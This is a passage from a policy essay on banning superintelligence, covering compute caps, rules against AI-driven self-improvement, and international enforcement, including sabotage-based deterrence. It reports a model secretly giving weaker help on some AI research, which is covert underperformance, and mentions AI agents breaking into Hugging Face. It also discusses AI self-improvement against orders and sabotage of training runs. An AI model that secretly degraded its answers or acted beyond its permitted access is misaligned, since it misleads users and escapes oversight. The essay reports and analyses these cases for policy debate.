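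A cap at these levels would have restricted little scientific work in mid-2025. Epoch AI looked for models above 10²⁵ FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing and found none that developers had disclosed. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have caught no known model. How much ordinary users would lose therefore depends mostly on how low governments set the cap, and the number of models affected by a lower cap would grow each year. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

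Size can also be a poor guide to ability among general models. Grok 4 wasn't markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer, and some suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' better methods. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By that estimate, a cap of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed Claude Opus 4 but banned Grok 4, despite their similar ability.

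Lowering the cap as algorithms improve needn't take useful abilities away from the public, as long as every kind of AI becomes more efficient at the same rate. If language models became six times more efficient each year and video generators twice as efficient, a cap lowered to match the language models would eventually fall below the compute that video generators need. An exemption for narrow models would prevent this, but regulators would again have to decide which models are narrow.

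### How much time a cap buys

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so any estimate of the time gained must assume a figure. The table covers two cases, in which a dangerous system built with today's methods would need 10 times or 1,000 times the cap. Both cases assume that the leading developers are already at the cap when it takes effect, that they would otherwise increase their training compute fivefold each year, and that the cap doesn't affect the pace of research.

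| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10 times the cap: years until danger, with cap / without | 1,000 times the cap: years until danger, with cap / without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 / 1.0 | 10.0 / 3.0 |
| 3 times | 2.1 / 0.9 | 6.3 / 2.6 |
| 6 times | 1.3 / 0.7 | 3.9 / 2.0 |
| 9 times | 1.0 / 0.6 | 3.1 / 1.8 |

At three times a year, the cap delays danger by a little over a year in the first case and nearly four years in the second. At six times, the delays are about seven months and a little under two years. If Amodei is right that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, most of these delays are worth having. All of them are much shorter than the twenty years ControlAI wants.

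A lower cap would last longer. Each tenfold cut adds 2.1 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate, so MIRI's limit would last 6.3 or 3.9 years longer than Aguirre's. But governments would have to ban many more ordinary models and monitor far smaller groups of chips.

They could also keep lowering the cap, but not indefinitely. If the compute needed to match a 10²⁷-FLOP model fell threefold every year, after twenty years it would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in under five minutes. Progress would almost certainly slow before then, since a capable model must need some minimum amount of computation. Even so, a ban meant to last for decades can't rely on a compute cap alone.

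The estimates also assume that research continues at roughly its past speed. MIRI would try to slow it by banning some of the research. *Mechanisms to Verify* warns that AI systems could instead take over AI research and find better algorithms faster than people do. If that raised the rate of algorithmic progress to 50 times a year, the top of the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a tenfold margin would last about seven months.

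## Can self-improving AI be banned without banning ordinary AI-assisted programming?

One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *A Narrow Path* thought the plan's main weakness was that inspecting large data centres does little to stop the search for better algorithms. A ban on AI that improves AI would at least keep AI systems from taking over that search. But programmers, including those who build AI, already use AI for much of their work, and a careless ban could make that work illegal.

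### Why advocates single out self-improvement

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2026) sets out the standard argument that an AI that could improve itself probably would, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The improved version would be better at making further improvements, and the process could continue until nobody could control the result.

ControlAI worries about the speed of this process. If each generation of models takes a year to build, engineers have months to find faults in a model before using it to help build the next one. If a generation takes a week, they have days, and any fault they miss may carry over into a successor that is harder to examine.

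Salib doubts that an AI would want to improve itself. An AI that built a more capable successor would face the same risk people face now, because the successor might have different goals and push its maker aside. This argument is a good reason to worry less about an AI secretly improving itself against orders, but it is less reassuring about companies, which tell their models to do AI research whatever the models might prefer. An AI could also become more capable without creating a rival, for example by acquiring more chips.

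Salib adds that people might build a dangerous superintelligence without help from AI. A ban on self-improvement would not prevent this, so ControlAI also wants a limit on general intelligence.

### The "major role" test

ControlAI would forbid any AI from playing "a major role" in improving AIs, but would allow trivial help such as correcting typos. In October 2024, a critic in the LessWrong discussion argued that any line between the two would be either far too strict to implement or far too weak to matter.

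The critic's main example was a search over hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as how quickly a model adjusts to its errors. A function that tries many settings and records the results takes only a few lines of code, and the critic would call it trivial. A regulator could reasonably disagree, since good settings make a better model. Programmers also often edit functions that an assistant has drafted. They could have written these functions themselves, but more slowly, and nobody can say how much time an assistant must save before its role becomes major.

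The critic expected laboratories to push for the loosest reading of the ban every time, because research is their main business. If the regulator accepted that reading, the ban would stop very little, but rejecting it would mean forbidding things that engineers do every hour.

The critic also thought the condition added little to the plan's other three, because the danger of an accidental runaway was disputed and other measures would work better against malicious groups.

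ControlAI replied that the rule covers only "found systems". That limits which AIs the rule applies to, but the critic was mostly asking how much those AIs may do. Every leading coding assistant is a found system, so the reply doesn't resolve any of the disputed cases.

A law can work even if some of its words are vague. Regulators often have to interpret words like "substantial", and they can publish examples and answer questions from companies. But ControlAI's examples date from when coding assistants mostly completed programmers' lines, and laboratories have since given AI much larger tasks.

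### What the laboratories say AI does

The best-known figures on AI-written code come from the AI companies themselves. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

This figure alone doesn't show that Anthropic would break ControlAI's rule. Some of the code presumably runs products and internal tools and is unrelated to improving a model. A thousand lines of routine code may also matter less than one line that changes how a model learns. Still, Anthropic would have a hard time persuading a regulator that Claude's help was trivial.

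Another of Anthropic's figures is closer to what the rule forbids. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, but the rule has no exception for supervised AI, and leading a project is a major role in the ordinary sense. Anthropic would probably have to stop or reassign much of that work. The figure is rough because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

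In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". The term means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The system falls well short of an independent researcher, but ControlAI's rule would probably forbid using it to improve models.

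However, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace that it can attribute to AI. This is compatible with Claude writing most of the code. Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code and AI cuts that part to a tenth. Their work then takes 64% as long as before, so they work about 1.6 times as fast. AI would have to halve their total working time to double their pace, and that total includes planning experiments and waiting for chips.

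In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had begun to improve about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. This is less reassuring, though tasks with clear goals may show more acceleration than the rest of a laboratory's work. Neither result shows runaway self-improvement, but they suggest that a rule against AI playing any major role in improving AI would apply some time before a runaway began, as ControlAI intends, and would considerably burden companies whose progress people can still follow.

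### Four cases

Suppose Larkfield's engineers are building a new language model and use their existing one in four ways.

An engineer using autocomplete types the first line of a function, then reads and accepts the model's suggestion for the rest. The plan allows this, since it permits AI to write trivial functions. If she accepts 200 suggestions a day, a regulator could argue that together they amount to a major role, but enforcing the rule that way would ban a use that the plan gives as an example of what it permits.

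Larkfield's engineers might choose a training method and have an agent write the pipeline, which is the software that loads the data, runs the training and saves the results. The agent writes 10,000 lines overnight. The rule probably forbids this, because it covers development as well as research and the agent has built most of the software used to produce the new model. Larkfield could fairly argue that its engineers made every decision that affects how capable the model will be, and many AI programmers would want the regulator to accept that argument.

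Suppose an existing model generates training data by writing a million worked answers, and engineers train a new model on them. The old model hasn't written any code or made any choices about the new one. If its answers supply most of what the new model learns, the rule should forbid the practice, because the old model's part in the improvement is very large. If they make up 2% of the data and mostly teach the new model to format tables, the practice is probably legal. Aguirre's compute accounting gives a clearer answer here because it doesn't depend on whether the old model's role was major.

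The rule clearly forbids letting an agent choose which experiments to run next, as Larkfield's legal assistant did when the engineers fell behind schedule. This is also the case closest to what advocates of a ban fear, because the engineers no longer decide the direction of the research.

ControlAI's rule wouldn't apply to the same agent if a shop used it to write payroll software, because payroll software isn't AI. The rule would therefore spare most people who program with AI and mainly burden those who build AI. The pipeline case would probably cause the most arguments because it most resembles ordinary programming.

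Anthropic tried to draw a similar line for its customers in June 2026, when it announced that its model Fable 5 would quietly give less effective help with some AI research, citing the risk of recursive self-improvement. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations (Willison, 2026). Willison, a programmer, disliked the idea of a model secretly giving worse answers about subjects such as chip design to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Researchers were outraged, and Anthropic dropped the policy.

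If Anthropic's estimate was right, software can separate serious AI research from nearly all other programming. But the policy was aimed at customers, so the estimate can't be used to predict how much of a laboratory's own work a similar filter would block. A regulator could at least avoid the secrecy by requiring models to refuse openly.

### Other places to draw the line

A law could set a maximum share of AI research that AI may lead. With a limit of 50%, Anthropic's 26% would be legal, and so would autocomplete and most pipelines. Anthropic's own ratings suggest that a company can produce such a figure, though an outsider would have to check it. The main weakness is that a share measures the amount of work, not its importance. An agent might lead only a tenth of the projects, including the one that produces a much better training method. The share can also change quickly. An inspector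 who visited Anthropic every February would have found almost no AI-led research in 2026 and missed the rise that followed.

A limit on measured acceleration would target the danger more directly. Companies could use AI however they liked until their progress became too fast. But a regulator would need to know how fast progress would have been without AI, and would have to wait long enough to be sure that a change was real. Suppose a company normally takes six months to develop each new generation of its AI, and using AI cuts this to three. A regulator who waits for two fast generations will act after six months, when the company has made a year's normal progress. If the next generation takes only a few weeks, the regulator may be too late.

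The law could instead require a person to approve each important step. This fits the usual definition of recursive self-improvement. Genetic Literacy Project's *What's behind Anthropic's warning about the accelerating development of AI* defines it as an AI designing, building and training a better version of itself without humans involved. The approval requirement would also leave most current practice unchanged.

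| Larkfield's use of AI | "Major role" rule | Rule requiring human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent writes a training pipeline | Probably forbidden | Allowed if an engineer approves the code before it runs |
| Model generates training data | Depends on how much the new model learns from it | Allowed if an engineer approves the data |
| Agent chooses experiments | Forbidden | Allowed if an engineer approves each experiment |

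Approval can become a formality. If an agent proposes 200 experiments a day and one engineer reviews them in an eight-hour shift, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She may approve them all because the last thousand caused no trouble. A law could require a minimum review time or a written reason for each decision, which would slow the process to a speed people can manage. Companies would still have a strong incentive to keep reviews as short as the law allowed.

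The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes identifying in advance the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power into spreading the benefits of existing AI or making automated research safer. Such a list would be much easier to follow than "a major role". It would also let AI continue to help with safety research, which ControlAI's wording might forbid if the research improved a model. But incentives may not stop a company that expects to gain far more by carrying on, and someone still has to find the right thresholds.

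Some legislators want to measure the problem first. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as Rep. Whitesides's office describes it, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track how much AI contributes to building new AI. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Monitoring wouldn't restrict development, but without it a regulator could hardly enforce a limit on AI's share of the work or on how much AI speeds it up, because the companies now hold most of the data.

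### How the Sanders-Casar bill words it

Sanders and Casar didn't mention self-improvement in their summary of 3 September. By 23 September it had become one of their main themes. In the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, Casar says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

The bill's own phrase, "automate or greatly accelerate", is broader than Casar's description of AI developing AI instead of humans. An assistant that lets engineers work three times as fast while they still make every decision doesn't fit that description, but it could easily count as greatly accelerating AI research. Casar's description covers the agent that chooses experiments, while the bill might also cover the one that writes pipelines.

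Ganglani (2026) writes in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that working engineers should worry more about this part of the bill than about its prison sentences. He calls automated hyperparameter search a weak form of self-improvement. A simple search program probably wouldn't accelerate research enough to be illegal, but a coding agent that designs its own tests and rewrites software based on the results might.

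Roll Call reported that the bill would ban systems that can modify their own functions. Read literally, that ban could cover a coding agent that writes itself a new tool or edits the file containing its standing instructions. Neither change makes the underlying model more intelligent, and Congress could exclude both by defining self-modification as changes to a model's weights or training.

The bill creates a larger problem for ordinary programmers by banning systems for what they can do. A model that can write good payroll software can usually write a training pipeline too, because both are mostly ordinary code. If that ability made the model illegal, both the shop and Larkfield's engineers would lose access to it. A developer could train the model to refuse requests about AI research, but the department might decide that the model still had the capability, especially if users could remove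 the refusals.

Casar's planned "skinny bill" could avoid this by regulating how AI developers use their agents. Congress might start by forbidding agents to choose and run experiments on new models without meaningful human review, while leaving autocomplete and pipelines alone. The drafters would give up one advantage of the present bill, under which an examiner can test a model without knowing who uses it or why. To enforce a rule about use, inspectors would need detailed records of what the agents did inside each laboratory and some way to tell whether the engineer who approved an experiment had understood it.

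## Can a ban work if some countries do not join?

A national ban binds only the people its government can reach. If the United States outlawed superintelligence, American companies might move the work abroad, or a foreign rival might build it first. Trump wrote that "we are leading now over China" and promised to keep the lead, according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*.

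Some supporters of a ban accept much of this objection. Leahy and Alfour expect that American companies barred from building data centres at home would build them in places such as the United Arab Emirates. They add that China's Alibaba openly aims to build superintelligence, so stopping every American company wouldn't be enough. The Sanders-Casar bill would forbid funding a banned system, which might deter an American company from paying for one in Dubai but would do little to deter Alibaba.

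### Does anyone gain by finishing first?

ControlAI argues that a country loses nothing by giving up an AI it couldn't control. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the builder is to lose control.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence and its rival doesn't, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If both hold back, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10% and neither country dominates.

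Suppose your government values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0. If both countries race, assume each is equally likely to win. The table shows the average value of each outcome to your government.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Your country races | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16) / 2 = 33 |

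A country does better to match its rival, holding back if the rival holds back and racing if the rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Carlsmith warns that in a stag hunt, governments that assume their rivals will cheat can cause them to do so.

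If your government thinks it could race alone with less than a 37% risk of extinction, racing is the better choice even when the rival holds back. Racing is also the better choice if your government thinks a world led by its rival is no better than extinction. A shared world, valued halfway between a world your government leads and one its rival leads, is then worth only 50, and holding back scores 45.

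ControlAI needs a stronger premise for a unilateral ban than for a treaty, which requires only that both governments think racing is very dangerous. In the table, a country that holds back while its rival races scores 16 instead of 33, so banning superintelligence alone leaves it worse off. That difference disappears only if superintelligence would almost certainly escape control whoever built it, because both scores then fall to about zero. Avoiding a second project could also offset this loss if that project would add enough to the total risk, as Carlsmith notes it might.

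A leader who doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless and won't want a joint slowdown either. Trump told the UN that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. As long as he believes this, a better-designed treaty is unlikely to win him over.

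### Who should stop first?

Six months before Sanders introduced his ban on superintelligence, he proposed a halt to building or upgrading large AI data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would keep the halt in place until Congress passed laws on several subjects, including federal approval of AI products, sharing the economic gains with workers, and protecting households from higher electricity bills. Existing data centres could keep running.

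To keep the work from moving abroad, the moratorium bill would also prohibit exports of chips and servers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries would qualify, since they would need laws that the United States itself had not yet passed. The result would be close to a worldwide embargo on American AI hardware. It would hurt the United Arab Emirates, which imports its chips, more than China, which makes some of its own.

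A month later, Leahy and Alfour called a domestic ban on new data centres "unilateral disarmament". They argued that companies would put the money into better algorithms and run stronger models in their existing data centres. They also thought the United States would be trusting its rivals to follow without any assurance that they would. Leahy and Alfour would use export controls to punish countries that break an agreement, whereas Sanders would impose them at once, while the United States was restraining itself.

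Both sides of this dispute want superintelligence banned everywhere, but they disagree about whether the United States should restrict its data centres before other countries commit to doing the same. A ban could begin in at least three ways.

A country can start a ban alone, as the United States would under the Sanders-Casar bill. It then doesn't have to wait for negotiations, and it shows rivals that it is serious, which matters in a stag hunt, where each side wants to cooperate only if the others will. The leading country can also use some of its lead to pause, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". If American companies were eight months ahead of Chinese ones, they could pause for almost eight months without falling behind. They would have less time if Chinese companies could copy American models during the pause.

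A country can also pause on condition that others follow, as in the first step of Aguirre's plan. Its threat to resume is believable because its companies would be eager to restart. But a rival could prolong the talks while its own companies kept training, so the pause would need a deadline and a way to monitor the rival. According to the moratorium bill, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Such statements are easy to make while a joint pause is unlikely, but they suggest that laboratories would resist a conditional pause less than an unconditional one.

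The third way is an agreement that takes effect only after enough countries have joined. ControlAI recommends this for data centres and other precursors. No country risks being bound alone, but the agreement may never take effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, adopted in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, and is still not in force thirty years later. Miotti's 2023 draft needed only two ratifications, so any two small countries could have brought it into force without binding the United States or China.

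Congress could combine these approaches by banning superintelligence now and passing limits on large training runs that would take effect once China adopted matching ones. Until then, companies could keep getting closer to superintelligence.

### Would the plan work inside China?

Even if China signed an agreement, its officials would have to carry it out. In June 2025, Apart Research, an AI safety group, ran an event with ControlAI at which participants looked for ways *A Narrow Path* could fail. One participant examined how the plan would work in China and questioned the assumptions that regulators would be independent, that local officials would enforce national rules, that companies would police themselves, and that the government would still want to comply years later.

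The assumption that regulators will be independent fits China worst. ControlAI wants regulators who can close a project even when politicians favour it. Chinese regulators serve a one-party state and can face pressure from the central government, local governments and companies at once. The participant pointed to earlier attempts to regulate electricity independently and to the abandoned share sale of the payments company Ant Group in 2020. A regulator under such pressure might understate one training run and then overlook a failed test, until a laboratory was close to superintelligence and the regulator knew it.

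The participant suggested asking China for regulators who are competent and accept outside inspection, rather than for independent ones. Chinese nuclear regulators work within ministries led by the Communist Party, yet they have a good reputation and cooperate with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is encouraging for civilian laboratories but less so for military ones, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chooses which of its nuclear sites to open to the agency.

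Local officials could also undermine the rules, since Beijing rewards them for growth and investment. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors. Provincial officials might protect a successful AI laboratory in the same way.

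For companies, the participant cited the retailer Pinduoduo, whose app exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. Its internal oversight was too weak to stop this. An AI laboratory might train several small models on chips bought on the grey market, pass an audit, and then merge them into a single model that should have required a licence.

China could also become less willing to comply. As long as it depends on foreign chips, it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the countries that supply them. Once it makes enough of its own, it would lose less by leaving the agreement. The participant therefore wanted rewards and penalties settled at the start, such as access to advanced chips, a senior role in the GUARD research project and sanctions for leaving. *A Narrow Path* puts off most of this until Phase 1.

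These findings come from one person's analysis and rely on examples from other industries, so they show how an AI agreement could fail in China but not how likely that is. Some of the weaknesses aren't specific to China. Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, the President could dismiss the secretary of the new American department at will. The participant also thought the United States might currently be the bigger obstacle to an agreement.

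### Two treaties from 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. It limited defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither country could attack without expecting a devastating reply. Each side monitored the other by satellite, and the treaty forbade interfering with those satellites. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving six months' notice.

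The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Carlsmith attributes the secret programme partly to the lack of effective verification.

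The history of biological weapons also shows that when one country gives up a weapon first, others may not follow. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States lost little, because it still had nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program.

The main difference was that satellites could detect violations of the missile treaty more easily. The Krasnoyarsk radar was impossible to hide, whereas a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory from above. Cheating on the missile treaty also offered less benefit, because neither side expected to have a missile shield that worked well any time soon.

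How easy an AI project is to hide depends on its size. A training run above Aguirre's cap needs buildings and power supplies that are hard to hide, but one just above MIRI's much lower limit could use hardware that fits in an office. As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous projects will be that small.

### How long could restraint last?

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building an AI capable of ending the world. He doubts it could stay confident for decades, mainly because governments can't easily restrict research on algorithms in other countries.

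He uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developers' compute would catch up in a little over two years if the leaders made no further progress, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Research might slow during a pause because there would be fewer people and chips for experiments, but AI that automates research could speed it up.

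The United States might be able to confirm that China had stopped building data centres, but ruling out a government team improving algorithms on hidden chips would be much harder. Carlsmith warns that the surveillance of researchers needed to be sure would be far more frightening than controls on chips. He is more optimistic about enforcement at home, where a determined government already deters other dangerous research.

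He also sees a problem with having an international body approve new systems. A national regulator can study a company's secrets without using them, because it doesn't build AI itself. But an international body would employ people from rival countries. If the United States submitted a safety case, American officials would expect the methods to reach Beijing and help any secret project there.

This makes an outright ban simpler to run across borders than a licensing system, since nobody has to reveal a design to get approval. The need to reveal designs returns when someone wants to lift the ban. Carlsmith expects fewer governments to accept a ban with no path to approval, and he wants any pause to leave room for safety research on real systems.

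Carlsmith still thinks restraint is worth serious effort. The first few years of restraint are the most useful for safety research, and political will could change quickly as AI transforms people's lives. But he worries that enforcement could concentrate power in one country or coalition, and that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. His assessment supports a ban of a few years much better than the twenty-year ban ControlAI wants.

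### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on fear of attack to deter states from building superintelligence. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because armies want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They also expect each side to suspect the other of continuing in secret, and states to break their promises unless threatened with force.

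*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If a country races towards superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it loses control of the system or keeps control and uses it to dominate them. They therefore have a reason to sabotage the project. If every government expects sabotage, none should start such a project.

An attacker would begin by spying on the developer's staff and computers. Hackers or bribed insiders could then quietly sabotage the training run to produce a bad model. The developer might not notice, because large training runs often go wrong anyway. The attacker would next launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missiles would be a late resort, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they are probably unnecessary. Burying a data centre for protection could make construction take three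 to five times as long, and the attacker could sabotage it before it was finished.

Deterrence of this kind doesn't depend on a treaty, so it also applies to countries that refuse to sign one. But Carlsmith finds it dangerously unstable, partly because it would fail if countries learned to defend their projects. It would also fail against a project too small to find. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues called this deterrence the default situation, but a year later Leahy and Alfour named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba as companies still openly pursuing superintelligence, so any fear of sabotage had not stopped them.

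An attacker could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous one. To prevent this, Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to allow inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was obeying the rules. They also suggest building data centres away from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. A treaty would normally cover much of this.

The treaty's supporters also want threats to back it up. Leahy and Alfour would punish violations with sanctions and trade embargoes, and they recognise a right of self-defence against countries that pursue superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks an agreement may need the possibility of cyber or military attack in case cooperation breaks down. A treaty therefore has a lot in common with deterrence, but it would let governments settle what counts as a violation before anyone attacks.

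### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed. On 22 September, Trump told the UN that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, Gulf News reported. At the same meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the United States and China to talk, as the Americans and Soviets had at the height of the Cold War.

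Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Despite its name, the dialogue is about AI in general, not a ban. The leaders also agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

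US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the plans on 10 November. The two governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alerts could be quite valuable if American AI agents broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, because Beijing might otherwise take it for an American attack. Sharing test methods could also help the two countries agree on which abilities are dangerous, though it would not give either the right to inspect the other's laboratories.

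Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule covers how AI is used, so a country could follow it while building a superintelligence, as long as a person approved each major military operation.

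Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it may still buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own chips. He said it was probably many years behind. If he is right, American chips will remain a useful bargaining tool for some time, but the US is using them to keep its lead and hasn't offered them in exchange for limits on AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs among the main unresolved issues.
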